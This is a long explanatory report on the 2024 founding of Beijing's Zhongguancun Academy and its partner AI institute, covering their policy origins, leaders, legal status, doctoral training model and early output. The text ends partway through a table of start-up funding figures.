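# The founding of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence in 2024

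## What was founded in 2024, when, and by whom?

The Beijing Zhongguancun Academy (北京中关村学院, ZGCA) is a Chinese institution that trains doctoral students in artificial intelligence and related fields. Its partner, the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence (中关村人工智能研究院, ZGCI), does frontier research and turns the results into products. Both were founded in 2024, and they share a campus in Haidian, in northwest Beijing. Officials describe them as "one body, two institutes" (一体两院), meaning two named organisations that develop as one. According to *（活力中国调研行）中关村两院“乘法效应”培育AI新人才* (杜, 李 and 贾, 2026), the official division of work is that the Academy concentrates on training people and on new ways of teaching, while the Institute concentrates on technology and its transfer to industry.

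China's Ministry of Education and the city of Beijing set up the Academy jointly, according to 首都教育's *新闻联播关注* (2026), the text of a state television report. Thirty-one partner universities, including Peking University, help to build the Academy, and all its students come from their doctoral programmes. The Institute's parent body is less well documented. labindex's *ZGCA*, an entry in an unofficial online directory, places it under the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, the city's science agency. labindex also calls the Institute "national-level", and 千龙网's *殷勇在北京中关村学院与中关村人工智能研究院调研时强调 聚焦人工智能赋能科学研究 打造全球人工智能创新策源地* (2026), a Beijing Daily report on a visit by the mayor, uses the same term for the Academy.

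The Academy also appears in English as Zhongguancun College, and since 2026 it has had a second Chinese title. In July 2026, *北京发布人工智能赋能科学研究实施方案* (吴, 2026) reported that a municipal plan for AI in scientific research called for building a "National AI Academy" to a high standard. Two months later, *首都产业一线科技人才走进高校系列宣讲启动，鲜活故事被搬进课堂* (刘, 2026) used "National AI Academy (Beijing)" as another name for the Zhongguancun Academy.

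Zhongguancun is Beijing's technology district, often called China's "Silicon Valley", as in Xinhua's *Chinese high-tech zones collaborate to boost AI industry innovation*. Its reputation goes back to Chen Chunxian, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who started a business in a warehouse there decades ago. Deep News' *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, an English translation of a Chinese article from February 2026, credits the district with China's first private technology firm and the first local law for a technology park. It counts 20,800 high-tech companies and 532 companies listed on a stock exchange there in 2024, across 488 square kilometres. AI companies cluster in the northwestern part, Zhongguancun Science City. According to Yuan (2025), in *Zhongguancun hosts advances in AI and develops industry's ecosystem*, that area has 70 percent of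 Beijing's AI "unicorns", startups worth at least $1 billion.

### The policy background

The two bodies are part of a policy that Chinese officials call the integrated reform of education, science and talent, which aims to plan universities, research and the supply of skilled people as one system. The report to the Communist Party's 20th National Congress, in October 2022, covered the three in a single chapter for the first time. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for coordinated reform of the institutions that govern them.

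According to Deep News, Beijing created a new institution, even though it already has 92 universities, because a university cannot easily change what it teaches. A new programme means rearranging departments, staff and money, and AI changes faster than universities can do that. Zhang Yaotian, deputy director of the city's education commission, said the commission wanted to "break traditional training models more broadly and thoroughly". He said this well after the founding, so it is better evidence of how the city defends the Academy than of why officials approved it.

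Existing universities were adding AI training at the same time. 中国石油大学（北京）高教研究所's *国内外高等教育动态* (2024), a policy digest from late September 2024, lists AI courses for students across disciplines at Fudan University and a class in "AI plus advanced technology" at Harbin Institute of Technology. It also includes the plenum's text and Beijing's tasks under it. The city's Party committee issued those 58 tasks on 20 September, according to 西安交通大学网络信息中心's *它山之石资料汇编* (2024).

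The municipal office that now oversees the policy cannot have designed the Academy or the Institute, because it was created after both. Beijing set up the office, a Party leading group for education, science and talent, in March 2025, according to 北京青年报's *北京中关村两院探索发展新范式* (2026). Deep News gives the date as 15 April 2025.

### The precedent of 2018

Beijing had a tested way of organising research outside universities and traditional state institutes, called the new-type research institution (新型研发机构). This Chinese policy label refers to a research body with more freedom over staff, money and topics than those institutes have. The city set up an early example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院), in 2018. According to 北京日报's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026), BAAI could choose its own research tasks and decide how to spend its research money.

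BAAI used that freedom to work on large models. In October 2020 it brought together more than 100 researchers from ten universities, research institutes and companies to build very large pretrained models of text and images. City officials approved extra money for computing power. Eight months later, in 2021, the team released WuDao 2.0, which Beijing Daily calls China's first trillion-scale model and the largest in the world. The project's technical leads and core developers included Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who founded the model companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI. The newspaper belongs to the city's Party committee and its main source is BAAI's own chairman, Huang Tiejun, so its account leaves out failures and costs. Still, the companies exist, and a city government would understandably want to repeat the experiment.

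The two institutions founded in 2024 differ from BAAI in purpose and training. In *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, Huang described BAAI's job as work that universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to do, with the incubation of companies as a by-product. The Institute's stated purpose includes getting research into industry. The Academy centres on doctoral training, whereas the WuDao project trained people mostly by letting them build something.

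The label has since spread. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) counted four new research and development institutions in AI by June 2025, and the state television report of June 2026 counted ten new-type research institutions in frontier fields. The television report calls the Academy a "new-type education and research institution", a slightly different phrase.

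### The sequence of events

The chronology has to come from later accounts, and neither Deep News nor 北京青年报 dates the decision to found the two bodies or its first public announcement. The earliest dated event is the start of work at the site, which Deep News places on the first day of the gaokao, the national college entrance examination. The gaokao opens on 7 June.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
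| October 2022 | Party Congress report joins education, science and talent in one chapter | Deep News |
| 7 June 2024 (year inferred) | Selection said to begin at the Haidian site | Deep News |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum calls for integrated reform | Deep News |
| By early September 2024 | More than 300 doctoral students chosen from 31 universities | Deep News |
| 13 September 2024 | Founding date of the Academy | labindex |
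| 20 September 2024 | Beijing's Party committee issues 58 reform tasks | 西安交通大学网络信息中心 |
| 28 October 2024 | Founding date of the Institute | labindex |

The gaokao exam day that Deep News mentions must have been in June 2024. Deep News wrote in February 2026 that it was "two years ago", which can't be exact because the gaokao is held in June. But 北京青年报 wrote on 15 June 2026 that the two bodies were less than two years old, so they were founded after mid-June 2024. According to Deep News, the exam was at most three months before the founding, which rules out the 2023 gaokao.

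What began on 7 June is less clear. According to the translation, "another significant examination" for the city's reform was starting in the Haidian Dayue Information Technology Park. That could mean the first selection contest for students, or equally be a figure of speech for the whole undertaking, with the students' selection following over the summer. The translation is rough (it turns Liu Tie-Yan, the Academy's president, into "Liu Tieran"), so the word "examination" is weak evidence for either reading.

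Zone C of the park then consisted of empty buildings that still needed construction work. By this account, the organisers fitted them out and chosen more than 300 doctoral students within three months. The Academy was still in Zone C two years later, according to 央视新闻's *活力中国调研行丨打破传统授课模式 这座学院校地联动培育科创人才* (2026).

On this timeline, the Third Plenum cannot have caused the founding, because work at the site began more than a month before the plenum met. The decision to start must have been made even earlier, since somebody had to find the buildings and approach the universities. Deep News lists the Party meetings first and then presents Beijing's reform as a response to them. The 2022 Congress report came early enough to have shaped the plan, but the project was already under way when the plenum gave it a national slogan.

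Labindex is the only source for the founding dates in September and October, and the directory does not describe what happened on either day. A Chinese institution can have several founding dates, since official approval, registration as a legal entity and the ceremony can fall on different days. 13 September was 14 weeks after the gaokao, just after the three months in which the Academy is supposed to have chosen its students. A formal opening at the start of the academic year would fit that date well. In 2026, the new students heard their "first lesson" on 7 September, as 刘 reported. Ministry approval fits less well, since one would expect it before 300 students had places, although institutions built this quickly do not always complete the paperwork first.

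labindex lists a news item about the Institute, headed "Established", under 28 October 2024 and credits the item to the Institute itself. This suggests a public announcement, though the Institute may also have been registered that day. If both dates are right, the Academy had its first students about six weeks before the Institute formally existed. Deep News instead reports that both bodies were founded within the same three months. The accounts may not actually conflict, since staff could have been working under the Institute's name well before any formal act.

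### The founding leaders

Liu Tie-Yan (刘铁岩) is the Academy's president. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2003 and spent about two decades at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research lab in Beijing. Microsoft Research's *Tie-Yan Liu* credits him with pioneering work on learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to order search results. His team produced LightGBM, a widely used tool for making predictions from tables of data, and Suphx, a program that reached the tenth rank on a Japanese mahjong platform.

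Liu later moved towards AI for science, the use of AI to do or speed up research in fields such as biology, materials and energy. The team published Graphormer, a model of molecules, in 2021 and TamGen, a model for designing drugs, in 2023. In 2022 he co-founded a global Microsoft laboratory for AI for science and led its Asian team.

No firm date for his appointment has been found. The Microsoft biography still presents him as an employee and lists a 2024 publication, so he was at the company for at least part of that year. The encyclopedia entry *Tie-Yan Liu* names him as president of the Academy, citing the Academy's website as of November 2025. By September 2026 he was also the Academy's Party secretary, and labindex lists him as chairman of the Institute.

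Shao Bin (邵斌), the Institute's president, came from the same Microsoft laboratory. Deep News dates his appointment to 2024 but gives no month. According to labindex, he holds a doctorate from Fudan University, created Microsoft's Graph Engine, and founded the company's research groups in computational biology and scientific computing. Shao distinguished the Institute from corporate laboratories such as Google DeepMind and from academic ones such as the MIT Media Lab. He wanted a platform on which companies, universities and investors would develop technology together.

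Of the eight senior people whom the directory labindex lists across the two bodies, five had worked at Microsoft Research. They include Qin Tao, a vice president of the Academy, who had led Microsoft's AI for science work in Asia, and Zheng Shuxin, the Institute's deputy director, who had headed the company's work on foundation models for science, large models that serve many scientific tasks. The other three came from Chinese institutions: Dong Bin, a Peking University mathematician and the Academy's executive vice president; Li Guoliang from Tsinghua; and Liu Chenglin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The directory repeats a description of the whole enterprise as "Microsoft Research Asia AI4Science 2.0", which goes a little far because the list reflects the staff of early 2026 and may include people who arrived after the founding.

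## What is each body in law, and how are the two linked?

The legal forms of the Academy and the Institute are not established, although it is easier to find out who runs them. Officials and newspapers describe each body in several ways, but none of these descriptions is a legal form. In China, an organisation's legal form determines where it registers, who owns its property, how it hires and who chooses its head. The name of each body's legal representative, the person who can sign contracts and answer lawsuits for it, is not established either.

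### Official descriptions

Beijing Daily, reporting on the mayor's visit in July 2026, called the Academy a "national-level new-type higher education institution" (国家级新型高等教育机构). "National-level" is a rank, and it suits a body that a ministry helped to found. The newspaper used 机构, "institution", rather than 高等学校, the term in China's Higher Education Law for universities and colleges. The law also has a catch-all category for other organisations that teach at this level, and the Academy might belong there, though a reporter's choice of noun is weak evidence.

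The sources also use different verbs for the Academy's founding. According to the state television report, the ministry and the city jointly "set up" (设立) the Academy. 张滢 (2026), in *在这里，人才培养被重新定义*, a front-page article in the education ministry's newspaper, wrote that they "initiated" (发起) it. An initiator can leave the formal founding to someone else, so the ministry's legal role could be anything from co-founder to sponsor.

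According to 张滢, a preparatory group for the Academy formed on 7 June 2024, and the first students enrolled on 13 September. The directory labindex gives the enrolment date as the Academy's founding date, so its entry is not evidence of when the Academy registered, or as what kind of legal body.

The policy label "new-type research institution" does not establish the legal form either. State television seems to count the Academy among Beijing's ten such institutions, but bodies with this label differ in legal form and answer to different authorities. Beijing-AISI, a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, has the label and answers to the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. According to its profile on the job site Zhaopin, an AI institute at Zhengzhou's airport economic zone also has the label and is formally a non-profit outside the state sector, although the zone's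 government committee co-founded it with a team led by a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### The legal forms open to them

A public university is usually a public institution (事业单位), a body founded for public benefit by the state or by another organisation using state assets. Under the State Council's *Provisional Regulations on the Registration of Public Institutions (Revision 2004)* (2004), first issued in 1998, public institutions register with the government offices that control official staffing. Those offices also set the number of permanent posts (编制). The government normally pays some or all of an institution's costs, and the authority above the institution usually appoints its head.

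Under the property rules *事业单位及事业单位所办企业国有资产产权登记管理办法*, a public institution has only the right to hold and use its state assets, which the state owns. The finance department at the same level of government issues a certificate recording this, which the institution needs when it draws up its budget or acquires or disposes of assets. The rules also cover companies that public institutions run, which constrains an institution that wants to start companies quickly.

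A social service organisation (社会服务机构), whose older name is "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), has more freedom. Han Kun Law Offices' *中国慈善法律研究报告之一* (2017) counted about 359,000 of them at the end of 2016. Such an organisation registers with a civil affairs department, and a second authority normally supervises its work. Its board governs it and hires staff on ordinary contracts, without state posts. It can receive donations, fees and government grants, but it may not distribute profits. The word "private" is misleading because a government body can back such an organisation, as in the case of the Zhengzhou institute.

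The third possibility is a company, which registers with the market regulator, belongs to its shareholders and can pay them profits. This would be an odd form for a school of doctoral students and is more conceivable for the Institute, whose work includes products, but none of the official descriptions suggests it.

A public institution is the likeliest of the three forms for the Academy, because two public authorities founded it to teach and existing public universities have that form. The Institute's form is harder to guess, since new-type research institutions come in more than one. labindex lists both bodies as "nonprofit", which would be true of either of the first two forms. It also lists a chairman for the Institute, which presumably therefore has a board. That fits a social service organisation well, but companies also have boards and some public institutions have councils, so it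 does not settle the Institute's form.

It is also unclear which government department supervises each body. Labindex is the only source that places the Institute under the city's science commission. The claim is plausible, since that commission houses the office of the municipal leading group for education, science and talent, according to 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily). No source names the Academy's supervisor. The city's education commission is a reasonable guess, because the official who explained the Academy's purpose to the press came from there. If both guesses are right, the two bodies answer to different parts of the city government, which the leading group is meant to coordinate.

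### "One body, two institutes"

The full official formula is "one body, two institutes, integrated development" (一体两院、融合发展). "One body, two institutes" could describe either one legal person or two. Under a common Chinese government arrangement called "one institution, two signboards", a single organisation with one staff and one set of accounts uses two names. But two separately registered organisations can also share leaders and buildings while each keeps its own accounts, staff contracts and debts. The unofficial directory labindex gives the two bodies separate founding dates and places only the Institute under the science commission. Both details suggest two legal persons, but an official source would be needed to confirm this.

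The Academy is responsible for teaching and the Institute for technology, but work is meant to pass between them. A doctoral student joins a research project at the Academy, which provides courses and supervisors. If the project produces something useful, the Institute helps develop it and bring it to industry, sometimes through a new company. Problems found in industry then become research topics in the laboratories. Beijing Daily reports that the two bodies jointly train leading figures in AI, so the Institute also has a part in education.

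北京青年报 calls this arrangement "shop in front, factory behind" (前店后厂), a phrase from traditional businesses that sold goods in the front room and made them in the back. The newspaper uses it for a "seamless" passage from theory to industrial application, without saying which body is the shop. The Institute is most naturally read as the shop and the Academy's laboratories as the factory, though the Institute's official task also includes frontier research, which is part of the factory's role.

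The two bodies write their joint name with a multiplication sign, as Academy × Institute. On a press tour in June 2026, Dong Bin, the Academy's executive vice president, told 杜 and colleagues that the sign means the two partners help and amplify each other, while a plus sign would only add them together, but he gave no measure of this effect.

### Shared posts, premises and projects

The two bodies are probably linked at the top by people who hold posts at both. Shao Bin, the Institute's president, is also a professor at the Academy. According to labindex, Liu Tie-Yan, who leads the Academy, also chairs the Institute, but no official or newspaper account confirms this. 张滢, who interviewed Liu, mentions only his Academy title.

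Below the top level, it is hard to tell which body employs and pays whom. Chen Kai leads research on embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and Wang Yue leads energy science. 北京青年报 says both men head these fields for "the two institutes" together, while state television introduces Chen as a supervisor at the Academy. Dong's count of about 200 teachers and researchers does not separate the two staffs.

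The evidence on premises is better, though still indirect. labindex gives both bodies the same address in the Haidian Dayue Information Technology Park. The state broadcaster's 央视新闻 confirms the address for the Academy and describes an open-air walkway running a few hundred metres from there to the AI Beiwei Community (中关村AI北纬社区) in zone D of the park, which offers start-ups cheaper computing power and funding. The walkway has sometimes been used to symbolise the link between research and industry, but it is not evidence of where the Institute is. The mayor's itinerary for one morning is more useful. Beijing Daily listed the Academy and the Institute as a single stop and the community as another, as one would expect if the two bodies share a site.

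The community operates separately from both the Academy and the Institute. Dong Bo, who runs its incubator, told state television that his side was like an incubator inside a school, and the Academy was like a school inside an incubator.

Projects give the clearest sign of how closely the two bodies work. Reporters credit the same things sometimes to the Academy and sometimes to both bodies:

| What | Credited to the Academy | Credited to both |
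|---|---|---|
| About 120 research projects | 张滢 | 杜 and colleagues |
| Carbon, a model that generates genome sequences | 张滢 | Beijing Daily |
| Shendu Jizhi (深度机智), a robotics start-up | 张滢 | Beijing Daily |
| A business school for AI | 张滢 | 北京青年报 |

None of these accounts credits any of the four to the Institute alone. The two bodies may pool their projects, or press officers may hand out one list that reporters attribute to whichever body suits the article. Either way, adding the Academy's figures to the joint figures would count the same work twice.

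张滢 goes further and attributes much of the Institute's official job to the Academy, saying that the Academy has a frontier research platform, an incubator and a venture fund. In November 2025 the Academy also became chair of a regional centre in Beijing for transferring AI technology out of universities. Liu calls the Academy's model 政产学研创金 (government, industry, teaching, research, start-ups and finance). A newspaper for teachers would naturally focus on the school, but the two bodies' work still seems to overlap a good deal and to differ mainly in emphasis.

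Funding would be the best test of whether the two are one body, but neither budget is known. The mayor, Yin Yong, told city departments and Haidian district to support both with computing power, data and space. This single instruction fits the official formula, but Beijing Daily reported no sums, and the support could come as one shared allocation or two separate ones.

### The foundation and the "garage platform"

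One part of the structure, the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy Education Foundation (北京中关村学院教育基金会), is a foundation, judging by its name. Foundations are non-profits that manage donated money for a stated purpose. They are few in China, but they receive more donations than any other kind of non-profit. Han Kun counted 5,523 foundations among 699,000 registered social organisations at the end of 2016. It estimated that foundations received 48.9 billion yuan in donations that year, against 19.4 billion for associations and private non-enterprise units combined.

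The foundation has a company under it that 北京青年报 calls the "garage platform" (车库平台), which is involved when research becomes a business. Staff of the two bodies may run start-ups part-time, and a new company may depend on intellectual property from their laboratories. The rules for sharing the proceeds, which the newspaper describes as generous, require the parties to settle the income from the intellectual property and the donated shares while the company is young.

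北京青年报 does not say who donates the shares or who receives them. Most likely, the founders give a stake to the foundation, directly or through its company, in return for the help they received. The newspaper gives no percentages, so "generous" is impossible to check.

It helps to settle these matters early. Shares in a new company are worth little, so giving some away costs the founders less than it would later, and investors can see who owns what before they put in money. Early rules also help with conflicts of interest. State television reported that Chen's students made up nearly half the technical staff of the company he founded. In such a company, it can be hard to tell afterwards which work came from the laboratory and which from the business.

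Property law may be another reason for using a foundation. If the Academy is a public institution, any shares it held would be state assets that it would have to register with a finance department. Shares that founders donate to a foundation belong to the foundation, which is a separate legal person. Neither body has publicly given this as its motive, and the explanation assumes that the Academy is a public institution, which is still a guess.

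The foundation's supervisor is also unknown, and other university foundations in Beijing are not a reliable guide. *北京理工大学教育基金会章程* (2026), the charter of the Beijing Institute of Technology's foundation, names the national Ministry of Civil Affairs as registrar and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as supervisor. Beijing Normal University belongs to the Ministry of Education, but its foundation's charter, *北京师范大学教育基金会章程* (2023), names the city's civil affairs bureau as registrar and the city's education commission as supervisor. The first foundation started with 20 million yuan and the second with 4 million. Both a ministry and a city back the Academy, so it could have followed either pattern.

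Control inside the foundation may be more predictable. Both charters provide for a Communist Party organisation. Under the charter of Beijing Normal University's foundation, the Party organisation gives its opinion on major decisions, large payments and large donations, and its head is invited to management meetings.

An annual report from the Academy's foundation could supply much of the missing information. 北京师范大学教育基金会's *2024年度工作报告* (2025) has headings for entities in which that foundation holds shares, for investment income and for dealings with related parties. A report from the Academy's foundation with the same headings should give the registered name of the "garage platform" company and any stake the foundation holds in it. It might also show whether the Institute benefits from the donated shares, which is unclear because the foundation has only the Academy's name but the sharing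 rules belong to both bodies.

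## How is doctoral training combined with research?

In June 2026, state television said the Academy's purpose was to train "leading talent" (领军型人才) in AI and interdisciplinary fields. This is the closest thing to a statement of the founders' aims, but the wording is the broadcaster's and came two years after the founding.

The Academy's leaders described a more ambitious aim. Dong Bin told 杜 and colleagues that the Academy and the Institute wanted to train a different kind of person by unconventional means. Liu Tie-Yan told 张滢 that China might one day have large numbers of world-class AI specialists who stay in the country, and that he hoped a good share of them would come from the Academy. In September 2026 he said the Academy would turn real industry problems into training topics, according to *大学“开学第一课”* (王璟瑄, 2026). He wanted students to work on "chokepoint" problems, the Chinese term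 for technologies that other countries could withhold. Neither man gave a number or a date by which to judge the result.

### Selection

State television says all students come from the partner universities' doctoral programmes, while 张滢 says they mainly do. Candidates can apply before their doctorate begins. Jia Zuolong (荚左龙), a physicist, attended a selection camp at the Academy in March 2025 and started there that September.

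According to 张滢, candidates first take tests in programming, mathematics and science. They then have an interview and take part in two contests, each running from eight in the morning until eight in the evening.

The first contest is a set of problems from industry that have no standard answer. Candidates may use any online tool and the Academy's computing clusters. Examiners mark the answers and watch how each candidate starts on an unfamiliar problem and what they do at each step.

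The second contest is a one-day hackathon in which teams invent a business. Candidates take a two-hour course in entrepreneurship the evening before. Each team then chooses an idea, uses AI to help design a product, writes a business plan, prepares publicity and pitches to several dozen judges from industry and venture capital. The judges score the teams with sticky notes, while observers follow the individual members.

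Dong told reporters that candidates are grouped into teams at random, but 张滢 wrote that they form their own teams of eight to ten. The rules may have changed from year to year. Random teams are a better test of whether someone can work with strangers from other fields, as the Academy's projects later require.

Dong said in 新京报's *活力中国调研行｜博士创业不到一年，AI产品用户覆盖28个省份* (2026) that the contests help the Academy judge candidates on entrepreneurial experience, work across disciplines, contributions to open-source software and the ability to define a problem. Jia, a former candidate, told 张滢 in *三轨并行的“闪电创业者”* (2026) that teachers even watched candidates play games to see who could lead, speak logically and cooperate. He also heard at the camp that the Academy did not judge students by their papers alone, which persuaded him that he had come to the right place.

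This process can find people an ordinary AI school would miss. Zhang Boya, a doctoral student from Nankai University's medical school, got into the first class even though she had no deep background in AI and knew little about mechanical engineering. The hackathon probably also favours confident speakers and people who like business. A quiet theorist could do well in the first contest and badly in the second, although the partner universities' admissions should already have screened candidates for academic ability.

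### Projects and courses

Doctoral students at the Academy join a project on their first day, whereas doctoral students commonly take courses before beginning their main research. Chen Kai, who supervises students in robotics, told state television that students discover from the project what they need to learn and then seek it out. The Academy has no academic departments. According to 张滢, each class of about 330 students includes more than 50 fields, from computing and materials to medicine.

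Qin Tao, a vice president, told 张滢 that there are four kinds of project: national strategic tasks, topics led by supervisors, students' own proposals, and a "future laboratory" for unusual ideas. Students who propose a project must defend its value before a review panel. Only 11 of about 120 projects began as student proposals, so most students presumably work on a question that somebody else chose.

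Students then pick courses to suit their research. Dong compared this to ordering individual dishes instead of a set meal. By June 2026 the Academy had more than 30 courses, according to 新京报.

The most unusual of these are short courses on new research. Each has eight class hours over four weeks and covers results from the previous three to six months. A teacher who repeats a course must replace at least half of the material. The Academy also teaches classic theory, so the three-to-six-month rule cannot cover all of its courses, although state television applied it to them in general. The doctoral qualifying exam is a closed-book test of mathematics and the foundations of AI, which Jia considers stricter than the exams at many universities. The exam matters because the Academy admits medical students and chemists, who could otherwise spend years using AI tools without learning how the tools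 work.

About 30 percent of the teachers come from industry, including a former chief scientist of the delivery company Meituan, and half of all teachers have studied abroad. Gao Jing, a doctoral student, told state television that visiting teachers were often co-founders or chief scientists of companies and brought problems from their own businesses to class. The academy and the institute also run more than ten campus laboratories with companies, which give students access to industrial data, computing power and specialists.

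### The breast-surgery project

The best-documented student project is a system for minimally invasive breast surgery, in which a surgeon removes tissue through a small opening without seeing it directly. Zhang Boya, Kong Di and four other doctoral students started it. According to 北京青年报, they met at the Academy and came from Nankai, Tsinghua, Beijing Institute of Technology, Beihang and other universities. Their subjects included medicine and computing.

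The students want to help surgeons see more clearly and cut more accurately and steadily. In June 2026 they were building a real-time 3D imaging system and adjusting a robotic arm. According to a state television report from their laboratory, they plan to fit a miniature cutting device to the end of the arm later.

Academy staff helped the students write their project proposal, and under the general rule for student projects the group would have had to defend it before the panel. The Academy then gave them money and a mentor from industry, and it holds regular meetings to check their progress. A group of supervisors from different disciplines advises them, and they take courses they need for the project.

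北京青年报 credits the group with technical breakthroughs in the surgical robot and in virtual simulation, but it gives no measurements, and neither report mentions tests on patients. The project is therefore good evidence of how the Academy brings a team together, but much weaker evidence that the technology works. The six members would probably not have met through their own departments, since a medical student in Tianjin has little reason to know engineers in Beijing.

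The project's six students are building one machine, but each presumably needs a separate thesis that satisfies examiners in a different field, a problem the press coverage doesn't mention. An imaging algorithm could make a good computing thesis, while a medical faculty might expect clinical evidence, which takes longer to collect. It is unknown how the group will divide its results or any patents.

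### Supervision, money and degrees

Under the Academy's joint training, students belong to a partner university and take courses and do research at the Academy. Jia's interview lists him as a 2025 doctoral student of both the Academy and Beijing Institute of Technology, where he continues his physics research. He also works on generative AI with a full-time supervisor at the Academy and runs a company that makes an AI assistant for lawyers.

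Jia therefore seems to have academic guidance in both places, but it is unclear who makes the final decisions about his thesis. Other joint doctorates in Beijing settle this in writing. 北京科技大学 (2024), the University of Science and Technology Beijing, published rules for a programme of about six students with Qiyuan Laboratory, a state AI institute. Each student has two supervisors, and the university and the laboratory draw up the training plan together. If the Academy's agreements with its 31 partners contain similar terms, those terms would answer most of the questions about supervision.

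The Academy funds student-led projects, and Jia says it also gave his company office space and resources for early development. It is unknown who pays the students' stipends and tuition.

The home university most likely awards the degree, since students keep their university affiliation and 新京报 describes the Academy as having joint-training arrangements with all 31 partners. Similar programmes work this way. In Capital Medical University's joint doctorate with Changping Laboratory, students take courses at the university, then do their research and write the thesis at the laboratory, and the university awards the degree, according to its admission rules (首都医科大学, 2021). Renmin University awards the degree in its programme with the mathematics institute BIMSA, although most of the supervision takes place at BIMSA, according to the recruitment notice *PhD Positions @ RUC–BIMSA Joint Program*.

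The closest parallel to the Academy is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the education ministry and the city of Shanghai also set up in 2024. It also selects doctoral students through camps with 31 universities. Zhuang reports in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* that its graduates receive a degree from their home university and a certificate from the institute. The Academy may well give a certificate too, since the same ministry helped found both, but this is unconfirmed.

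| | Beijing Zhongguancun Academy | Shanghai Innovation Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Education ministry and Beijing | Education ministry and Shanghai |
| Partner universities | 31 | 31 |
| First intake | More than 300 | About 800, from more than 3,300 applicants |
| Degree | Probably from the home university | From the home university |
| Certificate from the institute | Unknown | Yes |
| Change of supervisor and topic | Unknown | Allowed |

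Shanghai took in more than twice as many students in its first year and accepted about one applicant in four. The Academy's acceptance rate is unknown, so it is unclear which of the two is harder to enter. A more important difference may be that Shanghai's students can change supervisors and research topics, with more than 200 academic and industry mentors to guide them. Students who join a project on their first day need a way to leave it if it is wrong for them. Beijing's students can choose their courses and propose projects, but it is unclear whether they can change supervisors.

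If students receive their degrees from their home universities, they would still have to meet those universities' graduation requirements, even if the Academy tells them that papers are not the only measure. This would limit how far the Academy can change doctoral education. The requirements may be loosening, as Deep News reports that new rules could let projects created jointly by students and supervisors count towards degrees. But the article is about Beijing's universities in general, and several of the Academy's partners are in other cities, where the rules may not apply.

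### Benefits

Mixed teams can catch mistakes that specialists would miss. Wu Qianyun, a physical chemist from Xiamen University, joined a project that uses AI to study solid-state batteries. At first she and her teammates from computing often could not understand each other in meetings. When the computing students produced promising predictions, Wu suggested checking them against the physics of how ions move through the material. The team re-examined the data and the model and found that fluctuations in the data had strongly affected some of the results. 张滢 wrote that the whole project would have gone in the wrong direction without the check. The account is specific, but it is a single story from a favourable article.

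Students also start working with industry early. Jia joined a start-up programme called the "million plan" one month after he arrived. It chose ten students in its first round, and the teachers hoped to help them earn their first million yuan. The Academy introduced Jia's team to leading law firms in Beijing, where the students watched lawyers work and saw which tasks took the most time. The team registered its company in February 2026, five months after Jia enrolled.

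Being close to companies can also help with the research. Chen said that students who meet a problem at his company in the morning can discuss it with teachers and classmates at the Academy that afternoon, because the two are a three-minute walk apart.

### Risks

Documented criticism is scarce and comes from people who support the Academy, so it is not an independent assessment. Jia said that many doctoral students may worry about not graduating if they divide their time between research and a business, but he does not share the worry because he expects patents and products to lead to papers. He also said that some classmates find the qualifying exam stressful, though he approves of it. Officials in Shanghai call their own programme experimental.

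The remaining risks are inferences from how the system works. One is that a student's university and Academy supervisors may want different things. The university supervisor may expect steady progress on a physics thesis, while the Academy's project needs the student to work on a model or a product. The student then has to negotiate between two people who each have some power over the degree.

Commercial work may also crowd out research. Jia said he was putting a relatively large share of his energy into the company, and that his business partner had spent the summer of 2026 in a law firm in Xi'an, writing software beside the lawyers who would use it. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it may not lead to a doctoral thesis. The arrangement suits Jia, who came to the Academy to start a company and called it the best decision he had made. It could be harder on students who want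 to work on theoretical questions that take a long time to answer, and who see their classmates raising money.

The conflict of interest is greatest when supervisors employ their own students. Chen's students make up nearly half of the technical staff at his robotics company, and state television presented their work there as both product development and research training. 北京青年报 describes the company as having about ten people, which would mean no more than four or five students.

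Chen supervises these students and has a financial interest in what they produce. They may find it difficult to refuse extra work, move to another project or publish a result that the company would rather keep secret. The arrangement can still benefit students by giving them experience, contacts and possibly a job, and none has publicly complained about it. How well it serves them depends largely on whether they are paid, who owns their work and whether someone without a stake in the company judges their progress. The supervisor at a student's home university could judge that progress if he or she knows enough about the project.

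## What had the arrangement produced by late 2026?

### Students and projects

Dong Bin told 北京青年报 that the Academy had about 600 doctoral students by June 2026, after its second intake, about twice as many as in its first class. Two classes of the usual 330 would make 660, so Dong may have been rounding, or some students may have left. A third class arrived that autumn. 王璟瑄 counted nearly 300 new students at the opening lecture on 7 September, which would bring the total to about 900 if nobody had left.

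The number of research projects grew faster. Deep News reported more than 80 "organized research projects" in early February 2026, and 北京青年报 reported 120 in June. No new class arrived between those months, so the number of students per project fell from seven or eight to about five. The number of joint laboratories and research centres rose from 14 to 19 in the same period.

The Academy has also begun to teach schoolchildren. In March 2025 Haidian's education commission led the creation of the Beijing Youth AI Academy (北京少年人工智能学院), for pupils aged roughly 13 to 17. It had 60 pupils by June 2026, and they spend more than 100 days a year at the Zhongguancun Academy.

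### Start-ups and money

The published figures for start-ups are hard to reconcile. Two Beijing newspapers gave very different totals for the money raised, one day apart:

| Date | Source | Money raised (yuan) | Combined valuation (yuan) | Projects in incubation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Deep News | Nearly 200 million | About 1 billion, after investment | Over 100 |
| 14 June 2026 | 新京报 | Over 800 million | Over 6 billion, before investment | Some 20 |
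| 15 June 2026 | 北京青年报 | Over 300 million | Not given | Over 100 |

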